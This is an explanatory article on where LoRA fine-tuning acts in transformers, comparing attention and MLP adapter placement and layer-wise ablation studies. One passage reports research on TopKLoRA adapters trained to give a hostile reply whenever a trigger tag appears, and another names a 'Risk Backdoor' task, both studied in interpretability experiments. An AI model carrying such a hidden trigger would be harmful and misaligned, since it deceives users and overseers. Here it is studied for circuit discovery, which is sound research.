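# Where LoRA fine-tuning adds task-specific features in a transformer, and why changes to middle MLP layers are hard to read

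## What does LoRA change inside a transformer?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method of fine-tuning large neural networks, especially language models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower body of text, for example to make it follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning alters every weight, so each new task requires storing another complete copy of the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. One such addition took 35 megabytes of storage, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself.

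The small size of an adapter (the trained addition to one matrix, or the whole set of such additions) interests people who study how language models work inside. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over billions of parameters. An adapter has far fewer, and they explicitly define the directions it responds to and the directions it adds. Examining those directions may therefore show what the training put into the model, and in which layers. How well this works depends on the parts of the model around the adapter, particularly the MLP layers, which are hard to interpret even before fine-tuning.

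### The parts around the adapter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block known as the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at the top of the stack is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An output matrix then turns the final sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token.

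Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is one example. It has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and MLP layers 14,336 wide, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The attention block moves information between tokens. It normalises the size of each token's residual vector x, then multiplies the result by three matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, O, maps this average back into the residual stream. The block does this in many separate heads in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads of 128 numbers each but only 8 key and value heads, each shared by four query heads, so its K and V matrices each produce 1,024 numbers while Q produces 4,096.

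The MLP layer works on each token separately. Older transformers had two matrices here; Llama and most of its contemporaries have three, the gate, up and down projections. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual formula:

MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and squashes large negative ones to almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B the gate and up projections each expand the 4,096 numbers of x into 14,336, and the products of the two lists are the activations of the layer's 14,336 neurons. It helps to write out a single one. Neuron i has a gate direction gᵢ, an up direction uᵢ and a down direction dᵢ, and it adds

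SiLU(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) dᵢ

to the residual stream. The dot products measure how far x points along gᵢ and uᵢ, and the result scales a direction that is always the same. A neuron, in other words, already responds to something and writes something.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Most interpretability work treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with a single neuron. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the space has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

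The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for pulling such directions apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Df + d

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and f has many more entries than x. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while allowing only a few entries of f to differ from zero on any one token. Each column of D then serves as a candidate feature, and the columns together form a dictionary. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point to a weakness that follows directly from this recipe. The training rewards faithful reconstruction of activations, and a direction can be useful for that while having little influence on what the model goes on to do.

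### The LoRA update

Let W be any one of these matrices, with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW. Hu and colleagues conjectured that a useful ΔW can have very low rank, which means that it involves only a few independent directions, and they built the conjecture into the method by making ΔW the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, r is the rank, and α is a constant that the experimenter picks beforehand. Applied to an input x, this gives

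W′x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The frozen matrix W still multiplies the input x. Separately, A compresses x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a vector that is added to W's output. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, one can add the product BA to W and run the model with no extra computation.

LoRA papers differ in notation and settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula with A and B swapped. It cites evidence for setting α to twice the rank, while *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, keeps α at 32 regardless of rank. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the MLP layers for later work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* now recommends adapters on all weight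 matrices, with a default rank of 32, after experiments in which attention-only adapters did worse.

The product BA looks opaque until one writes it as a sum. Call the rows of A a₁ to a_r and the columns of B b₁ to b_r. Then

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a_r·x)b_r

and at rank 1 only one term remains:

W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

The number a·x is large when the input points along a, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The adapter multiplies b by this number and adds the result, so a acts as a detector and b is what the detector writes. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and used the values of a·x to record everything the adapters read as the model runs. The model has 64 layers, so this gives 448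 numbers per token, 256 from attention and 192 from the MLP layers.

The word "detector" is a slight overstatement, because a plain adapter has no threshold, whereas SiLU can keep a neuron's output near zero. The adapter adds some multiple of b at practically every token, and that multiple is negative where a·x is negative.

Where b ends up is a more serious complication. Masiak and colleagues note that only adapters on the O matrix and the down projection write straight into the residual stream. Take the down projection first. Its input is the list of neuron activations, so a is a pattern over 14,336 neurons and b is a fixed direction of 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. On the up projection the roles of the two spaces are reversed. There a reads the residual stream, b is a pattern over neurons, and what the adapter finally contributes to the stream is

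α(a·x) W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ b ]

For a rank-1 change to the up projection, the vector multiplied by α(a·x) varies from token to token because it depends on the frozen model's gate activations. On the gate projection, b is inside the SiLU, so α(a·x) cannot be factored out of the contribution. So in two of the three MLP matrices, a rank-1 change generally does not change the residual stream along a single fixed direction.

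LoRA's effect at the output of a single component can still be simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the vectors that trained adapters add at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors lay along the same line, pointing the same way or opposite ways, though the published histogram leaves out one task, Risk Backdoor. Such an adapter amounts to a conditional steering vector, which adds a fixed direction with a strength and sign that depend on the input.

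### How many numbers a rank-1 adapter has

A rank-1 adapter has one number for each input and each output of its matrix. The matrix sizes for Llama-3.1-8B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The file also lists the vocabulary size, 128,256 tokens.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Rank-1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
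| K | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| V | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| O | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |
| All 32 layers | | | 2,621,440 |
| Output matrix | 4,096 | 128,256 | 132,352 |
| Layers and output matrix | | | 2,753,792 |

The MLP holds about 81% of the weights in each transformer layer but only 67.5% of the LoRA parameters. This is because the number of weights in a matrix is the product of its two dimensions, while the number of parameters LoRA adds to it grows with their sum.

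Thinking Machines gives the rank-1 figure for this model as 3 million. The 32 layers alone come to 2.62 million, which already rounds to 3, so the headline number cannot show whether the company also adapted the output matrix. Its figures for higher ranks can:

| Adapter | Layers only (millions) | With output matrix (millions) | Thinking Machines' figure (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, rank 256 | 453 | 487 | 490 |
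| Attention, rank 256 | 218 | 252 | 250 |
| Both, rank 256 | 671 | 705 | 700 |
| MLP, rank 128 | 226 | 243 | 240 |

All four figures match when the count includes the output matrix, and none match without it. The input embedding has the same shape, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which of the two was adapted. The output matrix is much more likely, because Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* documentation for its own training service lists a switch for adapting it, on by default, and no such switch for the input embedding. If the output matrix was adapted, the runs that the article labels "attention" and "MLP" both had an additional adapter at the very end of the model, where it can shift token scores directly. The two runs would still have been treated alike, but neither would have adapted only the layers named in its label.

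### One update, many pairs of matrices

A and B are hard to interpret partly because different pairs of matrices can have the same product, a problem that isn't specific to transformers. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged, since (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA. The model's outputs therefore stay the same, even though the individual rows of A can look very different.

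A rank-2 case makes the trouble plain. Suppose a₁ responds to French text and a₂ to computer code, with written directions b₁ and b₂. Now store a different adapter, with rows a₁ − a₂ and a₂ and with columns b₁ and b₁ + b₂. It computes

((a₁ − a₂)·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)(b₁ + b₂) = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂

which is the original update. Anyone who opened the second file would find a row that responds to French and against code, and could easily build a story around it. No experiment on the model's outputs could tell the two files apart. When r exceeds 1, then, a single row of A means little by itself.

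The rewriting leaves the update ΔW unchanged, along with the space spanned by the rows of A and the space spanned by the columns of B. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put every adapter into a standard form by singular value decomposition. The decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The result is the same for every pair B and A that gives the same ΔW, except that the signs of the directions can vary and directions with equal strengths are not uniquely determined. But the decomposition imposes the right angles, and a model's features need not be at right angles, so a well-defined singular direction can still mix several features.

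Another solution is to change the adapter before training. Masiak and colleagues propose TopKLoRA, which passes Ax through ReLU and keeps only the k largest of its r entries. The rows of A can then no longer be mixed freely without changing the output. They can only be reordered or all rescaled by the same positive factor.

At rank 1, the matrix M is a single non-zero number c, which turns b into cb and a into a/c, so only the scale and sign of the two vectors can change. Having such well-defined directions is a large part of the appeal of rank-1 adapters for interpretability, but the directions may still be unreadable. Masiak and colleagues point out that a single direction will tend to respond to several things at once when it has to produce the entire effect of a fine-tune. Ward and colleagues found that their adapter directions were monosemantic only about as often as ordinary MLP neurons.

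### Three meanings of "where"

"Where a fine-tune acts" can mean at least three things. It can mean which weights changed, and by how much. It can mean where an adapter helps most when trained only there. Or it can mean which blocks carry the effect to the output. Researchers look for these blocks by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see what depends on it.

The question of where a fine-tuned behavior is located in a transformer can have three correct answers. For example, a rank-1 adapter on the down projection of layer 10 might add a direction b whenever the user asks for an answer in French, and layer 20, which is frozen, might respond to b by raising the scores of French words. Only the weights in layer 10 changed, but an ablation experiment would show that layer 20 is also necessary. An adapter in layer 15 might have learned the task better than one in layer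 10 or 20, if the frozen layers represent what the user wants more clearly by that depth.

The divergence also appears in real models. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the attention weights of published base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found the greatest distance in the top layers. They then trained LoRA adapters on chosen layers of OLMo2-7B and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Adapters in the middle layers scored 37.5%, compared with 28% for standard LoRA on all layers, while adapters confined to the top or bottom fifth of the layers did worse. The top layers, whose attention weights had changed most, were therefore a poor place for an adapter. The comparison is limited because the weight measurements leave out the MLP layers and come from different training runs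 than the adapters.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained small selected subsets of LoRA parameters and compared them with random subsets. Training the random subsets moved the weights about as far but barely changed the model's predictions. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, while the change in predictions was greatest in the later ones. The paper located that change with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. This shows where a difference becomes visible, which is only indirect evidence about which blocks produced it.

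In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering the causal question, though for full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. In four models of up to 7 billion parameters, they estimated how much the output depends on each connection between components, then checked the estimates by corrupting the signals. The components that mattered most were in a few layers, mostly different from those where attention patterns and internal representations had changed most.

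Ablation can mean removing an update to see what the model loses or keeping only that update to see what it retains, and the two tests can disagree. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, separates them because the layers after an edit can make up for a missing part. The results differed greatly in TopKLoRA adapters that Masiak and colleagues had trained to give a hostile reply whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Zeroing the top-ranked 1.2 to 6.8% of the adapter's row-and-column pairs stopped the reply completely, but a set that could also produce the reply with the rest of the adapter switched off had to be far larger. A further experiment, in which they confined the behaviour to known pairs during training, indicated that several different sets could produce the reply this way.

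## Does LoRA work better on attention or on MLP layers?

On ordinary transformers, LoRA usually works better on the MLP layers than on attention. But for several years most people put their adapters on attention, following the original LoRA paper, which tested only attention.

### How attention became the default

Hu and colleagues froze the MLP layers to keep the method simple and the adapters small, and their placement experiment compared only attention matrices. They limited GPT-3 to about 18 million trainable parameters across its 96 layers, so adapting more matrices per layer meant a lower rank for each. They tested the model on two tasks: WikiSQL, where it writes a database query to answer a question posed in English, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

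| Matrices adapted | Rank | WikiSQL accuracy (%) | MultiNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 8 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Q and K | 4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| Q and V | 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| Q, K, V and O | 2 | 73.7 | 91.7 |

The first row comes from the paper's separate experiment on rank, at the same budget. Using the whole budget on K also gave poor results. Scores typically varied between random seeds by 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI, so pairing Q with V instead of K clearly made a difference on WikiSQL. A low rank on several matrices also worked better than a high rank on Q alone.

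None of this is relevant to whether LoRA works better on attention than on the MLP layers. Still, Hu and colleagues adapted Q and V in most of their other experiments, and many later papers adapted only attention. Hugging Face's documentation for PEFT, its fine-tuning library, still uses Q and V as its example.

A programming error also helped turn early LoRA work away from MLP layers. In *A Note on LoRA*, a Microsoft follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, Fomenko, Yu and colleagues (2024) write that they lost interest in MLP adapters because their early results were inconsistent. Several months after the original paper was published, they found a bug in their MLP code. Once they fixed it, MLP adapters worked and often complemented attention adapters.

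*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) compared LoRA on the attention layers with LoRA on the MLP layers of BART, an older transformer with one stack of layers for reading text and another for writing it. On summaries of news articles, the MLP version scored 1 point higher on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. This advantage may depend on how many parameters are added. In a translation test, a related type of adapter did better on the MLP layers (36.4 against 35.6) when it added 2 to 4% to the model's parameters, but slightly better on attention (33.7 against 33.0) when it added only 0.1%. The paper didn't run the 0.1% test with LoRA.

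### The case for MLP adapters

Putting adapters only on Q and V, the default, worked less well when people fine-tuned larger models on general instructions. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and could not match full fine-tuning with adapters on Q and V. They needed adapters on every linear layer, and ranks from 8 to 256 then performed about equally well. Their appendix, however, lists the pair they searched as Q and K. If they ran Q and K, their result may understate how well the default works, since that was the weaker pair in Hu and colleagues' table. The search also included all the attention matrices together, and Thinking Machines summarises the overall ranking, from best to worst, as MLP plus attention, MLP alone, and attention alone.

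In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming problems at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. Attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only adapters or both together, and most of the gain from using both came from the MLP adapters. But the comparison was at equal rank, and the MLP adapters had more parameters because the MLP matrices are wider.

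Thinking Machines removed that advantage in 2025, in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512. The two main datasets were Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. The company measured log loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. For each condition, it tried a range of learning rates (the size of the training steps) and compared the best results. With one shared learning rate, a placement can easily lose to another just because that rate suits it badly.

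On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, despite having a similar number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Both runs probably also adapted the output matrix, where the attention run's adapter would have been larger, but the parameter counts are still close without that matrix. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no gain. The article gives the losses as curves rather than numbers, so the size of the difference between placements is less clear than its direction.

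The same ordering held for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, in this case eight. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter with one eighth of the nominal rank. This keeps the ratio of adapter parameters to frozen weights the same in the experts as elsewhere, but puts far more adapter parameters in the experts than in attention. Unlike the Llama experiments, the Qwen experiments did not include a comparison with matched parameter counts.

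Attention-only adapters also did worse in a small-data test on OpenThoughts3 and in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is correct. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, and estimated that each attempt supplies roughly one bit of information, or 320,000 bits in all. Even rank-1 adapters on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 852,000 parameters, so the attention adapters had room for all the information in the rewards, but they still learned less well. There is little independent confirmation of this result. In Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the article, LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on SmolLM3, but with adapters on all matrices and no attention-only run.

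A developer of the PEFT library checked the supervised result at a much smaller budget. PEFT's *Method comparison* lowered the rank of the MLP adapters until they had about as many parameters as the library's default adapters on Q and V:

| Matrices adapted | Rank | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q and V | 32 | 9,175,040 | 48.2 |
| Gate, up and down | 8 | 7,569,408 | 50.3 |
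| Gate, up and down | 10 | 9,461,760 | 51.3 |
| Gate, up and down | 12 | 11,354,112 | 52.2 |
| Gate, up and down | 32 | 30,277,632 | 54.8 |

Even the rank-8 MLP adapters, with 17% fewer parameters, beat the default. These results come from one developer's machine, and the attention adapters left out K and O. MLP adapters also needed more memory during training, 23.0 gigabytes compared with 20.7, despite near-equal parameter counts. Fomenko and colleagues had given memory as a reason to start with attention.

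### Replications and exceptions

Two studies found that LoRA works better on MLP layers than on attention when the model has to memorise something. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented names and telephone numbers, and separately on CounterFact, a dataset of counterfactual statements. MLP-only adapters beat attention-only adapters in every setting, at ranks from 2 to 64. As in the Llama-2 coding study, the adapters were matched by rank rather than by number of parameters, and some low-rank adapters restricted to part of the model failed to train reliably on the telephone numbers. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) used adapters to store the contents of documents. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 below MLP-only ones on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

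Some results in mathematics are exceptions. *Is Attention Enough?*, a 2026 experiment prompted by the Thinking Machines article, trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions and tested it on the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K. The model scored 84.5% before fine-tuning. Over three random seeds, it averaged 90.55% with attention-only adapters at rank 8 and 90.09% with adapters on all matrices. The experimenter had decided beforehand to treat any gap below one percentage point as inconclusive. Losses on held-out solutions were also nearly identical, at about 0.3363. The attention-only adapters therefore kept up with a set almost three times their size. The experiment didn't test MLP-only adapters, which might have done equally well.

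*Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that LoRA worked clearly better on attention in two small hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent blocks that carry a running summary from token to token. The scores after training on GSM8K were as follows.

| Adapters on | Qwen3.5-0.8B (%) | Falcon-H1-0.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 39.8 | 55.5 |
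| MLP | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| Attention and MLP | 14.8 | 49.2 |
| All eligible matrices | 37.5 | 50.4 |

The tests used at most 256 problems, so attention's lead over the MLP layers is four problems or fewer in the Qwen model and about twelve in Falcon. Each condition had one training run, and all of them used the same learning rate. In the Qwen model, attention and MLP adapters each helped alone, but together they left the model far worse than before training. Strangely, the full set of adapters, which includes both, did not have this effect. Borobia and colleagues argue against a simple training failure, because scores on other tests stayed normal. But without a learning-rate sweep, it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the placement itself or a learning rate that suited only some placements. Fomenko and colleagues noticed in practice that adapters on a small subset of matrices needed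 higher learning rates.

The studies agree less on whether adding adapters to attention helps once the MLP layers have them. QLoRA ranks adapters on both above adapters on the MLP alone, and Fomenko and colleagues also found the two complementary. Thinking Machines found no difference between using both and using the MLP alone. In the document-memory study, MLP-only adapters beat adapters on all matrices in most settings.

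A larger set of adapters can represent anything the smaller one can, so when it does worse, the cause must be training or generalisation to new text. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the loss on held-out solutions rose faster after the first pass through the data with adapters on all matrices than with adapters on attention only, reaching 0.346 compared with 0.339 at step 4,000. That looks like overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Whether attention adapters add anything may depend on how much data there is and how often training repeats it.

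### Why might the MLP layers do better?

The matched comparison on Llama-3.1-8B gave attention and MLP adapters the same number of parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain why the attention adapters did worse on that model, but how the parameters were distributed still could. The attention adapters needed twice the rank to reach the same total, and rank 256 is already a quarter of the maximum for K and V, which have only 1,024 outputs. Hu and colleagues had found that extra rank on one matrix helped less than adapting another matrix, so some of the attention adapters' parameters may have been in places where more rank was of little use.

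Thinking Machines suggests that the MLP layers matter because they hold most of the weights. The argument treats fine-tuning as a small step from the base model. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i, that is, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. A training step on token j moves the weights by ηgⱼ, where η is the learning rate, and to a first approximation this changes the log-probability of token i by

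η gᵢ·gⱼ

The table of all these dot products, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, describes how learning one token affects every other. Each dot product is a sum over all the weights, so it splits into two parts:

gᵢ·gⱼ = (attention part) + (MLP part)

Full fine-tuning uses the whole sum. Attention-only training uses only the attention part, which will usually be smaller than the MLP part because it sums over fewer weights.

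LoRA approximately preserves these dot products in the matrices it adapts. At the start of training, B is zero, so A's gradient is zero and B's is (α/r)GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the frozen matrix W. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* that, with the usual random initialization of A, the average of AᵀA is r/(3d_in) times the identity matrix, where d_in is the number of inputs to W. LoRA therefore multiplies each matrix's contribution by a constant on average. This constant is smaller for the down projection, which has the most inputs, so the match with full fine-tuning is only approximate.

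This account predicts much of what Thinking Machines observed. MLP-only adapters should perform almost as well as adapters everywhere, and attention-only adapters should learn more slowly from the first steps, even on a dataset too small to fill their capacity. But the company offered it only as a possible explanation and did not measure the two parts. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues indicate that counting weights is a crude way to estimate them. For every matrix in Qwen3-8B, they calculated the average squared gradient, divided by the number of inputs to allow for LoRA's starting point. One down projection, in layer 6, accounted for 14.7 to 18.2% of the total across the 252 matrices. The gate and up projections are just as large, but their values were small, much like those of the attention matrices. The results from the hybrid models, if they hold up, are a further difficulty, because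 attention was the best place for an adapter even though it made up only 4.4% and 6.4% of the models' weights, compared with 26.2% and 43.4% for the MLP layers.

The best placement may depend on what the model has to learn. *Towards a Unified View* proposed that MLP layers learn task-specific patterns in text, while attention learns relations between positions, which need less capacity to adapt. The memory experiments fit this well, since the model had to store new telephone numbers and other research has linked MLP layers to factual recall. Qwen3-8B may have needed only a small adjustment to use mathematics it already knew, and attention adapters were enough for that.

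The reinforcement learning result on MATH does not fit this explanation well, because that training also supplies very little new information, yet LoRA on attention still did worse. But the models also differ. Thinking Machines chose Llama for those runs because Qwen's original training included data that improves its mathematics. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the model would require training a single model on several kinds of task, with matched parameter counts and a separate learning-rate sweep for each placement, which none of these studies did.

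### A good placement need not be where full fine-tuning acts

A placement experiment shows what training can achieve in the chosen layers when everything else is frozen. We can't infer from it that full fine-tuning, which is free to change every layer, also makes its important changes in the MLP layers. Biderman and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest that MLP blocks are the main site of learning in LoRA, though they limit the suggestion to LoRA and their own datasets.

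For example, suppose a model's output is u + 3v, both weights start at zero, and the task requires an output of 1. Either weight can be trained alone to do this, ending at u = 1 or v = 1/3. If gradient descent trains both together, the gradient for v is three times as large, so v moves three times as far, and they end at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. The weight v then produces 0.9 of the output, even though u alone could have produced all of it. At a common learning rate, u would learn more slowly than v when each is trained alone, which is a clue that v would contribute more when both are trained. But a fair comparison of placements needs a learning-rate sweep, which removes that clue.

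Similar cases occur in real models. In one comparison run, Hu and colleagues trained only GPT-3's biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a weight matrix. The model scored 91.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 89.5% after full fine-tuning. This result is not good evidence that full fine-tuning works mainly through the biases.

Zhang and colleagues put a single adapter on one down projection, in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (counting from zero). After instruction training, the model averaged 61.8 on six tests, against 58.2 with LoRA throughout the model, while training 0.7% as many parameters. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so part of the lead may come from the single adapter doing less damage to what the model had already learned. The chosen matrix had the highest score before fine-tuning and throughout it on all four training datasets, so its rank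 reflects the starting model more than any task. In Qwen3-8B, for which the researchers published each matrix's share of the total score, the top matrix had less than 20%, so full fine-tuning would probably change the others too.

Full fine-tuning may also reach a different kind of solution, since in Biderman and colleagues' code experiments its weight changes had far higher rank than a typical adapter. Removing parts of an adapter that covers the whole model gives somewhat better evidence of where full fine-tuning makes its changes, because training could spread the adapter's changes across all the matrices. In Ward and colleagues' rank-1 reasoning adapter, removing all the MLP parts hurt performance far more than removing all the attention parts. Locating the changes made by full fine-tuning still requires measuring them in a fully fine-tuned model, or undoing them there block by block.

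## Which layers take up the change, early, middle or late?

Researchers have found the important changes in the first three layers, in the middle or at the top, depending on the study. Much of the disagreement comes from how the changes were measured, but the task and the model also matter.

### Where training puts the rank

*AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training. It starts with about one and a half times the total rank it will finally keep, then drops directions as training proceeds. The final total is fixed across the model, so one matrix can keep more rank only if others keep less. Each update is written much like a singular value decomposition, as a sum of terms λpqᵀ, where λ is the strength, p the output direction and q the input direction. A penalty during training keeps the directions nearly orthogonal.

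To decide which terms to keep, AdaLoRA estimates how much the training loss L depends on each number w in a term:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

This is roughly how much the loss would change if w became zero. The estimate comes from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy. AdaLoRA therefore keeps a running average of I(w), and another running average of how far I(w) strays from the first, and multiplies the two to get s(w). The importance of the whole term is

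S = s(λ) + (mean of s over p) + (mean of s over q)

At regular intervals, the method ranks every term in the model by S and sets λ to zero for the lowest-ranked terms. It doesn't change p or q, so a term dropped by mistake can come back.

In DeBERTaV3-base, a text classification model with 184 million weights, most of the rank went to the MLP layers and the top layers. In a separate placement test on MultiNLI, with 0.28 million trainable parameters in every run, adapters in the top layers did better than adapters in the bottom ones. This is evidence that the top layers' share of the rank wasn't just an effect of the score, which includes a gradient and may favour the top because gradients are often larger near the output.

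Biderman and colleagues defined rank differently in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* and got a different answer. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code, subtracted the original weights, and counted the singular directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in the difference. The middle layers needed more directions than the first and last layers, and MLP matrices needed more than attention matrices. After 0.25 billion tokens, the counts were already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank.

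A small update can have a higher count than a large one. An update with a single direction of strength 10 has a sum of squared singular values of 100 and needs only that direction to reach 90% of it, while an update with a hundred directions of strength 0.1 has a sum of 1 and needs 90 directions. Biderman and colleagues note that adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum much like that of full fine-tuning, and that a task may need far fewer directions than it takes to reconstruct the weights. Their result therefore shows that full fine-tuning spread its changes over more directions in the middle layers, but not whether those layers changed most or mattered most.

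### Which blocks does an adapted model depend on?

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, used ablation to measure the contribution of each layer. They trained rank-8 adapters on Q, K and V in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They did this separately for four datasets: general instructions in Chinese (Alpaca-ZH) and in English (Alpaca-EN), programming tasks (Code-Alpaca) and dialogue (Dolly). Then they ablated one attention block or one MLP layer at a time. If t is the token that the adapted model considers most likely after the text x, the score of block c is

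S_c(x) = |p(t|x) − p_c(t|x)|

where p is the adapted model's probability and p_c is the probability after ablating c. The final score is an average over many texts.

The MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the total and the attention blocks for 41.6%. The MLP share ranged from 57.3 to 59.5% across datasets. No MLP layer had an adapter, however. The adapters changed what the attention blocks added to the residual stream, and the frozen MLP layers responded to that change. The 58.4% is therefore at best evidence of which blocks carry the change to the output, not evidence that the MLP weights are a better place for adapters. When Zuo and colleagues instead ablated the adapters on one type of matrix at a time, V accounted for about 46% of the attention effect and Q and K for about 27% each.

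Only layers 0, 1 and 2 were among the seven highest-scoring layers on all four datasets. Code-Alpaca's list also included layers 10, 12 and 14, while Alpaca-ZH's included layers 17 and 23. For each pair of datasets, Zuo and colleagues divided the number of layers on both lists by the number on at least one. The mean over the six pairs was 39.5%, and they conclude that the important layers depend heavily on the task.

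Two random lists of seven layers would overlap by about 18% on this measure, so the datasets do have something in common. The remaining difference is not all due to the task, because the lists overlapped by only 65% even when Zuo and colleagues repeatedly scored the base model on fresh samples of 30 texts from one source. The Chinese and English Alpaca lists overlapped by 75%, which suggests that the language of the instructions made little difference.

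A more serious problem with the score itself is that ablating a block measures everything the block does, including what it did before fine-tuning. Suppose ablating layer 0 lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 in both the base model and the adapted one. Layer 0 then scores 0.7, even though the adapter has changed nothing.

The paper's figures suggest that much of the layer ranking arises in this way. Zuo and colleagues also ranked the layers of the base model, which has no adapter, by setting each block's output to zero, and compared this ranking with those from five adapter configurations. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and every configuration shared five of its top seven layers with the base model.

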